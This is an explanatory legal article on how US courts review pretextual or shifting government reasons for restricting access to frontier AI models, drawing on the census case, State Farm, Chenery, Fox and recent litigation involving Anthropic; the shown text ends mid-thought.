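# Can US courts detect pretext in government restrictions on access to frontier AI models?

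## What is a pretextual reason, and how do courts review government reasons?

In 2026 the US government restricted access to several frontier AI models, the most capable AI systems, each time citing security or safety. The Pentagon barred Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, from defence work; an export-control order in June took two deployed models offline; and officials steered the release of others. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon's reasons "appear pretextual". In September, a divided appeals court panel accepted the Pentagon's national security rationale in a related case, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

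A pretext is a stated reason that is not officials' real reason for a decision. Courts also call it a contrived reason. An access restriction is any government act that limits who may use, buy or release an AI model. When a federal agency imposes one, challengers usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a 1946 statute that lets courts set aside unlawful agency decisions.

### Four faults in a government reason

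Suppose a federal agency forbids its contractors to use a certain AI model, and writes in its order that the model leaks confidential data. Four different things could be wrong with that reason:

- The reason may be weak. The agency's own tests found no leaks, but officials misread them. They believed what they wrote, and they reasoned badly.
- The agency may have changed its reason without explanation. In March it approved the model as secure; in June it banned the model on the same evidence and never mentioned the approval.
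- Lawyers may have invented the reason afterwards. The order cited only "national security", and the argument about leaks first appeared in a court brief. This is a post hoc rationalization. It may be a perfectly good argument, and a court will still disregard it.
- The reason may never have been the real one. Officials had decided to punish the company because its chief executive criticised the President, and they picked data leaks as the ground that would look best on paper.

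Only the last of these is pretext. A judge can find the others by comparing documents, without deciding what anyone was thinking. The Supreme Court set the rules for this in cases such as *State Farm*, *Fox* and *Chenery*.

A pretextual reason can still be a reasonable one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), a case about adding a citizenship question to the census, the U.S. Supreme Court majority first held that the Commerce Secretary's choice was reasonable and reasonably explained. It then held that the explanation was contrived and sent the decision back.

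Courts often treat weak and shifting reasons as evidence of pretext. Judge Lin relied on the Pentagon's changing justifications, its skipped procedures and how quickly it produced a file after announcing the result. But an honest agency hurrying out of real alarm can produce much the same evidence, including a thin file written over a weekend.

### When a sound reason and a bad motive coexist

Officials often have more than one reason for a decision. A procurement chief may worry that a model leaks data and also resent the company that makes it. A court cannot set the decision aside under the APA because of the resentment alone. The U.S. Supreme Court held in the census case that judges may not reject an agency's stated reasons simply because the agency might also have had unstated ones. The majority observed that politics, public relations, foreign relations and national security routinely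 influence policy without appearing in the agency's explanation.

Justice Clarence Thomas, who dissented on this point with two colleagues, would find pretext only where the stated reason "did not factor at all" in the decision. The majority set no such limit. It noted that the official reason had played an "insignificant role" and that the evidence as a whole did not match the Secretary's explanation. That leaves some room for a challenger who can show that safety was a minor consideration but not that it was absent.

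Free speech law treats the same facts differently. Under the same-decision test, if the company shows that its public criticism was a substantial motivating factor, the government must prove that it would have acted the same way without that motive. Judge Lin stressed that showing officials could have reached the same decision on safety grounds is not enough. The procurement chief's honest worry about leaks still helps the government's case, but the government must prove that this worry alone would have led to the same decision.

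### The course of a lawsuit

A challenger must first show that the United States has consented to be sued. In 1976, Congress gave general consent to suits against agencies for remedies other than money damages. A lab that wins under the APA can therefore have a court cancel an unlawful order, but it cannot recover damages for the sales it lost in the meantime.

The challenger must also have standing. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) says this requires a concrete injury that is traceable to the government's action and likely to be repaired by a favourable ruling. A lab that has lost contracts should have little trouble showing this. A business that built its products on a model and then lost access is also injured, but it may have to show that the lab would restore the service if the court lifted the restriction. Someone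 who merely thinks the policy is bad for the country has no standing.

Next, the defendant must be an agency. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the President is not an agency, so plaintiffs cannot use the APA to challenge the President's own orders, though they can still bring constitutional claims. Donohue (2026), in *The National Security Administrative State*, notes that lower courts apply this rule only where the President is responsible for the final step that affects the parties. If an agency takes that step, the APA generally applies.

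Congress also made four accommodations for national security. It excluded military commissions, courts martial and wartime authority in the field from the APA's definition of an agency. It exempted military and foreign affairs functions from the APA's procedures for making rules and, separately, from its procedures for deciding individual cases. It also applied the definition's exclusions to the government's consent to be sued. Security agencies are still subject to some court review. Donohue finds hundreds of cases that involve the APA, on subjects including munitions, frozen assets and security clearances.

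Two further exceptions can end an APA claim early. First, another statute may bar review, although courts presume that Congress wants review unless there is clear evidence otherwise. Second, Congress may have given the agency so much discretion that a judge has no standard to apply. Courts keep this exception narrow. The usual example is a law that let the Director of Central Intelligence dismiss an employee whenever he thought it advisable.

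Courts can normally review only final agency action under the APA. The agency must have finished deciding, and the decision must fix someone's rights or obligations or otherwise change their legal position. The Congressional Research Service explains that press releases, negotiating positions and recommendations to the President often don't qualify. If an official phones a lab and suggests that it delay a release, a court may have nothing to review under the APA, even if the lab complies. But judges consider an action's practical effect as well as its form. Judge Lin treated a social media post by the Secretary of War as final agency action because it ordered military contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic immediately.

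If the case gets that far, the judge turns to the administrative record, the documents the agency had before it when it decided. The agency compiles this record itself. In an ordinary APA case, the judge only checks the agency's explanation from the time of the decision against those documents. A narrow exception lets a court allow inquiry into officials' thinking and admit evidence from outside the record, such as private emails and testimony, on a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". This standard is hard to meet for a challenger who suspects pretext, because officials who are hiding a motive are unlikely to put it in the record, and without something in the record the challenger may never see the outside evidence. Thomas made the same observation in the census case, as a reason why findings of pretext should almost never occur.

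In arbitrary-and-capricious review, the judge checks the record to see whether the agency looked at the relevant evidence and explained how that evidence led to its choice. The challenger has the burden of persuasion. The judge must uphold a reasonable choice even if he or she would have chosen differently. According to the Congressional Research Service, courts sometimes defer even more to predictions that rest on scientific or technical expertise. A forecast of what a new AI model might do if hostile actors used it could well qualify.

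When a challenge succeeds, the court has two main remedies. It can cancel the decision, which is called vacatur, or it can send the decision back to the agency for better reasons and leave it in force in the meantime. Courts in the western states choose by weighing how serious the errors were against the disruption that cancelling the decision would cause.

### The presumption of regularity

Throughout the case, courts apply the presumption of regularity, the assumption that officials acted properly. According to Lawfare, judges start by accepting the government's stated reasons as its true reasons and its factual statements as accurate. They depart from this only if there is substantial evidence of irregularity, bad faith or pretext.

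There are reasonable arguments for this presumption. Executive officials swear an oath to the Constitution, as judges do, and the U.S. Supreme Court regards an inquiry into their motives as "a substantial intrusion" on another branch of government. Agencies also often make small mistakes, and the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *When Government Gets it Right* (2025) points out that the presumption keeps such mistakes from paralysing them. A political appointee's early preference for a result is not suspicious in itself. New agency heads arrive with policies they want to carry out and ask their staff to find a lawful way to do it, and the majority in the census case saw nothing improper in that.

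Thomas objected that opponents of almost any important policy can allege a hidden motive, and that if courts credit thin evidence, they will find themselves in "an endless morass of discovery and policy disputes".

Judges in national security cases may not have the information behind the government's decision. In a 1948 case that Donohue quotes, the Supreme Court called it intolerable for judges to overturn executive action based on secret intelligence they have not seen. An agency that excludes an AI supplier may know something it cannot publish. If a judge wrongly takes its silence as a sign of pretext and overturns the exclusion, a compromised model could end up running inside a military network.

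Judges have nonetheless become less trusting. Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025) counted over 35 cases in September 2025, and over 60 by late November, in which courts distrusted the government's information or representations. By March 2026 Just Security's count had reached 90. Distrust is a much looser category than a finding of pretext, and the count does not show how often judges still take the government at its word. The trend itself alarms some experienced lawyers. Andrew Mergen, who spent three decades at the Justice Department, sees an urgent need to protect the presumption of regularity, according to Harvard Gazette's *Voice of DOJ experience makes case for ‘deference doctrine’* (2025).

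The Supreme Court returned to the subject in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), a case about the President's removal of a Federal Reserve governor. Chief Justice John Roberts repeated a line from his census opinion: judges are "not required to exhibit a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free". Just Security's *U.S. Supreme Court’s Rejection of the “Presumption of Regularity”* reads this as permission to examine a President's own motives. The law professor Adrian Vermeule, who dislikes the decision, reads it similarly. The decision can also be read more narrowly, as only setting a high bar for what counts as "cause" to remove a governor. The difference matters for AI cases because a cause requirement gives judges something to test a stated reason against, while a statute that simply lets an official act for national security may give them much less.

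### Three legal routes

A challenger can combine several kinds of claim in one lawsuit, and the officials' motive plays a different role in each. The table uses retaliation for speech as its constitutional claim because motive matters most there. A due process claim concerns whether the government gave proper notice and a chance to respond, so it can succeed even if the officials had good motives.

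| Route | Does motive matter? | What evidence can the court consider? | Who carries the burden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| APA claim | Yes, if the stated reason was not the real one. An additional, unstated motive is not enough. | Normally the administrative record only. More after a strong showing of bad faith. | The challenger. |
| Constitutional claim (retaliation for speech) | Yes. Protected speech must have been a substantial motivating factor. | Declarations and other extra-record evidence, often with discovery. | The challenger first. The government must then meet the same-decision test. |
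| Ultra vires claim | Generally no. The issue is whether the official had the power to act. | Not limited to the administrative record. | The challenger, who must show a plain excess of authority. |

The evidence entries for the two routes outside the APA describe the practice of federal courts in the western states, which Judge Lin applied. Courts elsewhere may be stricter.

An ultra vires claim alleges that an official acted wholly outside legal authority. It can be useful where the APA is unavailable, for instance against agencies carrying out a presidential order, but it is hard to win. The Supreme Court held in 2025 that, for such a claim against an agency to succeed, the agency must have acted entirely in excess of its delegated powers and contrary to a specific statutory prohibition. The Court also held that the claim is unavailable to anyone who already has a meaningful chance of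 review under a statute. In California, Anthropic won on its APA and constitutional claims but lost its ultra vires claim against the President's order because it had mentioned the relevant procurement statutes only in passing.

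## When is a shifting or contradictory safety reason unlawful without proof of motive?

Where APA review is available, a court can strike down an access restriction even if it assumes that every official was sincere. The agency loses if the reasons it gave at the time do not support what it did, or if it reversed itself without explanation. The presumption of regularity protects the agency less here than against a charge of pretext, because a judge can accept everything an order says and still find that it fails to address an important issue.

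### The agency's own reasons, given at the time

The rule against post hoc rationalizations comes from a dispute over shares in a utility holding company. Between 1937 and 1940, the company's managers submitted a series of reorganisation plans to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). During that time they also bought 12,407 of the company's preferred shares, openly and at a fair price. The SEC refused to let them convert those shares into stock in the new company, as other shareholders could. It believed it was applying a rule courts had already set for people in positions of trust.

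The Supreme Court held in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943) that courts had laid down no such rule. The SEC's lawyers also made a better argument, that managers control the timing of a reorganisation and the SEC knew from long experience how they could exploit that. The Court agreed that the SEC had the power to act on such grounds. But the SEC had not done so, and the Court would not make that policy judgment for it, because Congress had given that job to the agency. Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, points out that courts are more lenient with statutes, which they regularly uphold on grounds that Congress never stated.

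An agency that loses because of its reasons can often come back with better ones. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, thought it pointless to send the case back to the SEC. "The Court can require the Commission to use more words," he wrote, but he doubted that more words would make its purpose any clearer. He was partly right, because in 1945 the SEC reached the same result again, this time relying on its own experience and the aims of the statute. The Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1947, in an opinion by Justice Frank Murphy, who had joined Black's dissent.

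Murphy also stressed that an agency must state its grounds clearly enough that judges do not have to guess at them. An order that restricts an AI model for "national security" without further explanation is vulnerable on this point, unless the agency can show the judge a fuller explanation, perhaps classified, that it wrote at the time.

### Reasons that fit the evidence

In 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to fit new cars with either airbags or automatic seatbelts. The department's road safety agency estimated that this would prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, and it expected 60% of new cars to have airbags. By 1981 manufacturers were planning automatic belts for about 99% of new cars, mostly of a kind that owners could easily detach permanently. The agency decided it could no longer count on much benefit from a requirement costing about $1 billion, and scrapped it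 entirely.

The Supreme Court found this unlawful. Justice Byron White, in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), listed four faults that normally make a decision arbitrary and capricious:

- The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.
- It entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem.
- Its explanation runs counter to the evidence it had.
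- Its explanation is so implausible that neither expertise nor a difference of view could account for it.

All nine justices agreed that the agency should have considered requiring airbags. If detachable belts did not work, airbags were the obvious alternative, and the agency still considered them effective. Yet its statement did not discuss that option. Industry lawyers told the Court that airbags might not suit small cars and that the public might dislike them. These could have been good reasons, but the agency had not given them.

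The Court split 5–4 on the seatbelts. The agency had cited "substantial uncertainty" about whether people would use automatic belts. White accepted that an agency may act on serious uncertainty if the record supports it and the agency explains itself, but he found that this agency had overlooked inertia. A reconnected automatic belt keeps working until somebody detaches it again, so even occasional users might end up wearing it regularly. Four justices thought the agency's explanation on this point was adequate, though not a model.

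This part of *State Farm* matters most for AI because officials who restrict a model are usually predicting misuse that has not happened yet. They do not have to wait for proof, but they must set out the evidence they have and generally must explain why they are acting before looking for more.

Recent decisions differ on how closely judges should examine an agency's reasoning. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), five justices paused an Environmental Protection Agency plan to cut ozone-forming pollution from 23 states. Other courts had already blocked the agency decisions underlying the plan in 12 of those states. The majority thought the agency had probably failed to answer a warning that its cost calculations might not hold for fewer states. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting with three colleagues, wrote that critics had barely raised the point and that the calculations did not depend on how many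 states were covered.

*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) was much more favorable to the government. A lower court had faulted a federal board for approving an 88-mile railway in Utah without studying in depth the oil drilling and refining the line might encourage. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent and told judges to defer to an agency's reasonable choices about how far such a study should go.

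The two decisions can be reconciled because the *Ohio* majority thought the EPA had left a known problem unanswered, whereas the railway board in *Seven County* had identified the wider effects and explained why it would not pursue them. An agency defending an AI restriction will cite *Seven County* for its choice of which risks to study closely, and a lab will cite *Ohio* if it raised a specific objection and got no answer. But *Seven County* concerned a statute about environmental reports, and a judge could decline to extend it to an order that shuts a company out of a market.

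### When an agency changes its mind

Until 2004 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) generally did not penalize broadcasters for a single, passing swear word. It then reversed that policy and found two live awards shows on Fox indecent. An appeals court wanted the FCC to explain why its old reasons no longer held. The Supreme Court ruled in *F.C.C. v. Fox Television Stations, Inc* (2009) that the appeals court had demanded too much. An agency that changes policy must show that it knows it is making a change and give good reasons for the new policy, but it need not persuade a judge that those reasons are better than the old ones.

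The Court said an agency must give a fuller explanation when its new policy rests on factual findings that contradict its earlier ones, or when people have seriously relied on the old policy. AI restrictions can easily involve both, since an agency may have certified a model as secure and customers may have built products on it.

*Fox* also contains some of the government's best arguments. The FCC had no study showing that stray swear words harm children, and the Court did not demand one. It said that faulting an agency for lacking data it could readily get is different from insisting on "the unobtainable". An agency cannot run a controlled trial of whether a model will help a hostile state attack a power grid, but it can test whether the model finds and exploits known software flaws. If it has not, a judge may well ask why. Justice Antonin Scalia and three colleagues added that pressure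 from Congress had spurred the FCC's change, and they saw nothing wrong with that.

The Labor Department gave a much weaker explanation in *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016). Since 1978 it had said that car dealers need not pay overtime to service advisors, the employees who sell repairs. In 2008 it proposed to write this into its regulations, but in 2011 it adopted the opposite rule. According to the opinion, the department "said almost nothing" about why, although dealers had built their pay plans around the old position. The Court therefore held that judges must interpret the statute without giving the new rule controlling weight.

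*Encino* may be of limited help to a lab. The Court said a summary explanation may be enough in other circumstances, and it put particular weight on decades of reliance on the earlier policy. Few customers have used any frontier model for more than a year or two. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote separately to stress that the decision created no heightened standard for policy changes.

The latest major ruling, *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025), makes it harder to show that an agency changed position. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had given e-cigarette makers guidance on how to apply for approval, then rejected applications for flavoured products. A lower court called this a "regulatory switcheroo", as Howe reports in *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute*, but a unanimous Supreme Court disagreed. According to the National Law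 Review, the lower court was too eager to read ambiguous, heavily qualified guidance as a definite position. The justices also held that a belief about how an agency will use its enforcement discretion is not a "serious reliance interest" (quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA’s Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes*, 2025).

After *Wages*, a lab has little basis for a challenge if it relies on an official's encouraging remarks or the lack of objections to earlier models. A formal approval is a better basis. For example, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that Anthropic had received a facility security clearance after 18 months of vetting.

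Lawyers disagree about how far the change-in-position doctrine reaches. In 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. suggested that challenges to an agency's changed reading of a statute no longer had a legal basis, because courts no longer defer to such readings. The doctrine survives, according to a post responding to the court on the law blog Notice & Comment. This dispute should not affect most safety cases, because an agency that first calls a model secure and then calls it dangerous has changed its view of the facts rather than its reading of a statute.

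### Five kinds of shift

| Shift | What a court asks under the APA | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A new reason appears in litigation | Did the agency rely on it when it decided? | Lawyers are only spelling out a reason already in the record. |
| Two officials give different reasons | Who had the power to decide, and what reason did that person adopt? | One of them spoke loosely, or about a different part of the decision. |
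| An official's conduct contradicts the reason | Did the agency know of the conflict when it decided, and did it deal with it? | Officials made a necessary exception, or were negotiating terms that would remove the risk. |
| A reversal follows new tests | Did the agency acknowledge its earlier finding and explain why the new tests outweigh it? | The tests found a real problem. |
| Similar models get different treatment | Did the agency identify a relevant difference? | The models have different safeguards or users, or the agency began with the most urgent case. |

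A challenger's simplest argument is that the government first gave its reason in litigation, because judges disregard such reasons. But it is hard to tell a new reason from a fuller account of an old one. The Pentagon argued in court that its ordinary purchasing powers could not deal with the risk Anthropic posed as a subcontractor. Judge Lin answered that the memorandum behind the designation never mentioned this concern. If the memorandum had discussed suppliers at every level, she might have accepted a later declaration about subcontractors as added detail.

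Officials are allowed to disagree in public. If an agency head restricts a model because of cyber risk and a White House adviser says on television that the company is unpatriotic, the remark could matter a great deal to a retaliation claim. But in arbitrary-and-capricious review, the judge starts with the agency head's written reason and gives the remark little weight unless the record shows that the agency head acted on it.

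If an agency was already using a model on sensitive systems when it declared the model unsafe, its decision should have addressed that contradiction. It could not have explained conduct that came after the decision. Such conduct also usually falls outside the administrative record, so a challenger generally needs the bad-faith exception to introduce it.

An agency's reversal is hardest to challenge when it follows new tests. In *State Farm*, the Supreme Court accepted the agency's doubts about whether its seatbelt surveys applied to all drivers, because that question fell within the agency's expertise. A lab that answers a government test with its own has shown that experts disagree, and courts usually side with the agency in such disputes. The lab needs to show a more basic flaw, such as that the agency tested a version the lab had already withdrawn or never mentioned that it had previously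 cleared the model.

*Fox* also helps the government defend unequal treatment, because the Supreme Court said that agencies may move in small steps. An agency can restrict one model first and its rivals later. That defence weakens if the agency admits that the rivals pose the same risk. According to Judge Lin, the Pentagon conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other "black box" models. After such a concession, an agency has to base the restriction on something about the company, which the statute must allow it to consider.

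### A worked example

Suppose a statute lets an agency limit the use of software that creates a serious cyber risk. In January the agency clears a new model for general use. In February its testers find that the model can break into the control systems of water plants. The lab offers the agency in writing to add a filter that blocks requests to do this. In March the agency restricts the model to vetted users because of the February tests.

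Much of the March order looks sound. Congress told the agency to consider cyber risk, and the tests support the finding. The order should acknowledge the January clearance, but a short explanation of what the new tests found would probably be enough, since customers have had only two months to rely on the model.

But the order does not mention the filter. This resembles the airbag problem, because the agency knew of an alternative aimed at the very risk it described. The government can fairly answer that in *State Farm* the agency had already found airbags effective and written them into its standard, while nobody had yet tested this filter. White also made clear that agencies need not consider every conceivable alternative. A judge might have accepted that answer if the agency had given it in March. The lab can make its case with just its own letter and the order, without private emails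 or testimony and without suggesting that anyone lied.

In June, after the lab sues, the agency's lawyers argue that the government no longer trusts the lab. Under *Chenery*, the judge disregards that argument and reviews the March order only on the agency's original ground, cyber risk. The agency could instead issue a new order in June based on lack of trust, which the court would review as a fresh decision. If the agency found that the lab had concealed a break-in, its loss of trust would bear directly on cyber risk. If it found only that the lab's executives had been rude to officials, it would be relying on a factor the statute does not cover.

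In September the lab installs the filter and the agency lifts the restriction. Lifting it is consistent with the March reason because the risk fell, and a judge should not infer a bad motive from it. But it fits the June reason badly, since a filter does not make a company more honest. The agency would have to explain the connection, for instance by showing that it can now check the filter without relying on the lab's word.

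Lifting the restriction may end the lawsuit, since the court may have nothing left to decide unless the agency could easily impose the restriction again. If the case continues, the agency may argue that ignoring the filter in March was a harmless error. The FDA made that kind of argument in *Wages*. It had not considered the companies' marketing plans, but WLF's *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, L.L.C* (2025) explains that the FDA had rejected other companies after reading plans that were not materially different. The justices left the issue for the lower court. Judge Lin applied a demanding test, under which an error is harmless only if it clearly had no bearing on the procedure or the result. The agency in this example would struggle to meet that test, because it changed its decision once it considered the filter. The court would probably have upheld the order, whatever officials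 thought of the lab, if the agency had tested the filter in March, found that users could get around it one time in five, and written a single page saying so.

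## How did the Supreme Court find a contrived reason in the census case?

In *Department of Commerce v. New York*, decided on 27 June 2019, the U.S. Supreme Court for the first time overturned an agency decision solely because it found the stated reason contrived.

### From a preference to a formal request

The US government counts its population every ten years. The count determines how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives and affects how much federal money it receives. Congress lets the Secretary of Commerce take the census "in such form and content as he may determine". The form asked every household about citizenship until 1950, and only a sample of households after that. The Census Bureau, which runs the count for the Commerce Department, resisted asking everyone again because it expected some noncitizens to stop responding.

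Wilbur Ross became Commerce Secretary in early 2017 and began working to restore the question about a week later. His policy director did not know why Ross wanted it, but thought his own job was to "find the best rationale". He looked for another agency that would ask for the data, and tried the Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department office that runs the immigration courts, without success. He then asked colleagues whether Ross could add the question without a request from another agency.

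Commerce staff also suggested the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, which enforces the Voting Rights Act. That law bars states from drawing electoral districts in a way that dilutes minority votes. To decide whether a minority group could form a majority in a district, courts look at how many of its members are citizens of voting age, so more detailed citizenship data might help. The division showed interest only after Ross personally contacted the Attorney General.

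On 12 December 2017 the Justice Department formally asked for a citizenship question, in a letter that drew heavily on contributions from Commerce staff and advisers. The Census Bureau offered to discuss other ways of supplying the data, but the Justice Department declined.

Ross announced his decision in a memo on 26 March 2018. He wrote that he was acting on the Justice Department's request and gave no other reason for needing the data.

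Eighteen states, several cities and counties, and a number of immigrant and minority groups sued. The government filed its administrative record in June 2018. At the Justice Department's urging, Ross soon added a memo disclosing that he had been considering the question since early 2017 and had asked whether the department would request it. The plaintiffs argued that the record must be missing documents. The judge ordered the government to complete it, and the government agreed to add more than 12,000 pages, including emails about the search for an agency willing to request the question. The judge also allowed depositions of some officials, but the Supreme Court put Ross's on hold.

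In January 2019, Judge Jesse Furman of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York set aside Ross's decision in *State of New York v. United States Department of Commerce*. He held that the evidence did not support the decision and that the Voting Rights Act reason was a pretext, but he did not find that the plaintiffs had proved an intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court took the case without waiting for an appeals court because the government needed to finalise the census form for printing by the end of June.

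### Reasonable on the evidence

Chief Justice John Roberts first rejected Furman's view of the evidence. The Census Bureau had recommended using existing government records instead of adding a citizenship question. Those records did not cover about 10% of the population, so the Bureau would have had to estimate citizenship for some 35 million people with a statistical model it had not yet built. If the form asked the question, it would have to estimate citizenship for only 13.8 million people, though some respondents would answer falsely. The Bureau thought its own approach would give better data, but it could not measure the size of the errors under either approach.

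The Bureau also predicted that the question would cut responses from noncitizen households by 5.1%. Ross replied that the surveys behind this prediction were longer and more intrusive than the census form, so people might have ignored them for other reasons. Roberts found this reasonable. He wrote that Congress had given the choice to the Secretary, and that the Bureau's predictions were only evidence for him to weigh.

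Justice Stephen Breyer and three colleagues strongly disagreed. The Bureau had estimated that 630,000 more households would not respond, and it had told Ross that the question would make the citizenship data worse. Breyer also knew of no case in which a lack of more precise data had hurt enforcement of the Voting Rights Act. He would have struck down the decision whether or not the reason was a pretext.

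An agency head who restricts an AI model against the advice of technical staff can rely on this part of Roberts's opinion, at least if the staff's forecast is uncertain and the agency head explains why it is unpersuasive. A challenger who can show only that the agency head overruled the experts will probably lose.

The justices divided differently on each part of the case:

| Issue | Holding | Justices who joined |
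|---|---|---|
| Standing | At least some of the states could sue. | All nine |
| Constitution | The census may ask about citizenship. | Roberts, Thomas, Alito, Gorsuch, Kavanaugh |
| Reviewability | Courts can review the Secretary's choice under the APA. | All except Alito and Gorsuch |
| Evidence | The evidence supported the decision. | Roberts, Thomas, Alito, Gorsuch, Kavanaugh |
| Census Act | Ross did not violate it. | Roberts, Thomas, Alito, Gorsuch, Kavanaugh |
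| Pretext | The stated reason was contrived, so the decision had to go back to the agency. | Roberts, Ginsburg, Breyer, Sotomayor, Kagan |

Roberts was the only justice who found the decision reasonable and still refused to let it stand.

### A mismatch with the stated reason

Roberts agreed with the government that much of Ross's conduct was ordinary, including his early preference for the question and his search for support from other agencies. He wrote that no particular step in the process stood out as "inappropriate or defective".

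But Roberts concluded from the evidence as a whole that the Justice Department's request could not adequately explain the decision. Ross had presented Commerce as responding to a routine request from another agency, when his department had gone to great lengths to obtain that request. Roberts called this a "significant mismatch" between the decision and the rationale.

Justice Clarence Thomas saw an innocent explanation for each of the main facts:

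| What the majority relied on | How Thomas explained it |
|---|---|
| Ross began work on the question with no sign that he had the Voting Rights Act in mind. His staff first approached two offices that do not enforce it. | Officials thought the data would also help with immigration and national security. |
| Commerce staff proposed the Voting Rights Act reason, and the Civil Rights Division took an interest only after Ross contacted the Attorney General. | Officials in both departments agreed that the question would help enforce the Act. |
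| The Justice Department's letter drew on Commerce's contributions and asked specifically for a census question. | The acting head of the Civil Rights Division drafted the letter, and five other Justice Department lawyers reviewed it. It explained why census data would be better. |
| The Justice Department refused to discuss alternatives with the Census Bureau. | It had already considered the issue, and the Bureau's staff wanted to talk it out of the request. |

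Thomas also pointed out that Ross changed his plan after hearing from the Bureau. Ross at first wanted only to add the question, but he ended up combining it with the government records that the Bureau preferred. Thomas wrote that when two readings of the evidence are equally plausible, the presumption of regularity requires a judge to choose the one that does not accuse an official of bad faith.

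Some of Thomas's explanations are persuasive on their own. His explanation of the letter is the weakest because, as Breyer noted, the official who wrote it later agreed in testimony that the question "is not necessary for DOJ's VRA enforcement efforts". Thomas's explanation of the early approaches also creates a problem for the government. If Ross wanted the data for immigration policy, he could have said so in his memo but didn't.

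The majority's test for a contrived reason therefore compares the agency's account of why it acted with the evidence of how it reached the decision. Roberts described a "disconnect between the decision made and the explanation given", wording that Flesch (2022) usefully corrects in *Honesty in Reason*. The explanation conflicted with the evidence of its origin, not with the decision, because a citizenship question would have supplied the kind of data that the Justice Department had requested.

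Furman had concluded that Ross acted for reasons "unknown but unrelated to the VRA", and Roberts, writing for the majority, affirmed the result without saying what Ross's real reason was. This helps challengers considerably, because a lab making an APA claim would only have to prove that the reason officials gave does not account for what they did. It would not have to prove that they wanted to punish the lab, favour a competitor or please the President.

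Ross had given only one reason, so once the majority concluded that it was contrived, nothing else in his memo could support the decision. Flesch advises agencies to state at least two reasons, and most government lawyers would probably say the same. But an agency could also use this advice to get around the ruling, by inventing several reasons. A judge could reject them all, but the challenger would have to find evidence against each.

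### The dissenters' warning

Thomas wrote that the majority had "opened a Pandora's box of pretext-based challenges". His example was a 2015 order in which the Federal Communications Commission placed internet providers under stricter regulation. A dissenting commissioner said the agency had changed course only because President Barack Obama told it to. Republican Senate staff later reported that the agency had arranged meetings with supporters of the new policy, that its chairman had regular contact with presidential advisers and that career staff worried about inadequate public notice. Thomas thought this closely resembled the evidence against Ross. He added that even an unsuccessful lawsuit would let political opponents harass officials with depositions and delay.

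He also objected that the APA lists six grounds for setting aside agency action and does not mention pretext. The government had weakened its position on this point by conceding in the lower court that a finding of pretext would justify sending the decision back.

Justice Samuel Alito would have rejected the APA claim without reaching pretext. He thought the Census Act left the choice of questions entirely to the Secretary, and that giving reasons for an unreviewable decision does not make it reviewable. He warned that any of about 1,000 federal trial judges could now order Cabinet officers to be questioned over an alleged hidden motive. Roberts answered the argument about discretion by pointing to limits in the Census Act, including its rules on statistical sampling and the duty to conduct an accurate count.

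Alito's argument could matter more in an AI case if the statute lets officials restrict a technology whenever they consider it advisable. Even then, a constitutional claim could proceed, as the government accepted in the census case.

Roberts did not respond to the internet example, but he set limits that would probably have protected that order. Most of Thomas's evidence concerned political influence, which the majority accepted as routine. Roberts also agreed with the government that Furman had ordered depositions too early. He stressed that courts rarely see such an extensive record in these cases, and that this should remain rare. In reply to Thomas, he argued that accepting contrived reasons "would defeat the purpose of the enterprise," because the APA requires agencies to give reasons so that courts and the public can examine them.

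These limits do not entirely answer Thomas's objection, because an official cannot easily tell in advance when a series of steps that are each proper will together amount to a contrived reason. The safest course is to describe the process accurately. Ross could have written that he had wanted the citizenship question from the start, that he had asked the Justice Department whether it would be useful, and that he found its answer convincing. A judge might still have doubted that the answer convinced him, but the memo would not have misdescribed how the request came about.

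Legal scholars also disagree about whether the ruling was right. Murray (2020) argues in *Reconceptualizing Pretext's Role in Administrative Law* that an agency should win if it gives a sufficiently reasonable justification, even if that justification hides another one. This argument is strongest when the danger is real. If a model can help attackers shut down a power grid, the public benefits from a restriction whatever officials think of the lab.

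Flesch replies that people cannot participate meaningfully in government decisions if agencies hide their reasons. A business that objects to a proposed rule will answer the reasons given in the proposal, and will waste its effort if officials are acting on different ones. The same could happen to a lab that spends months fixing a security flaw when the agency really objects to the lab's refusing a contract.

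Thomas was right that the Supreme Court had never made such a ruling, but it was less novel in the lower courts. Flesch describes a 1994 case in which the Interior Secretary gave a single reason for rejecting an agreement between Indian tribes and oil and gas companies. A federal appeals court found the reason was a pretext and overturned the decision.

### After the ruling

Roberts sent the decision back without forbidding the citizenship question, so Ross could still offer a better explanation, but there was almost no time before printing. On 11 July 2019, President Donald Trump gave up on adding the question and ordered agencies to share their existing citizenship records with Commerce. The Census Bureau had originally recommended using such records. The Congressional Research Service (2019) thought the retreat had probably made the remaining legal challenges moot.

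Two later events bear on Ross's explanation. In July 2020, Trump told Commerce to estimate the number of immigrants living in the country illegally, so that he could exclude them from the count used to allocate House seats. This purpose was unrelated to the Voting Rights Act, but it is only weak evidence of what Ross was thinking three years earlier. More direct evidence came in July 2021, when, according to Flesch, the Commerce Department's inspector general told congressional leaders that Ross had misrepresented the reasons for the question in testimony to Congress. The Justice Department declined to prosecute.

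Nobody appears to have published a systematic count of how often courts have since relied on the census case to set aside an agency decision. In 2022, Flesch called the evidence "scant" and gave four examples, none of them a clear case of a court overturning a decision for pretext:

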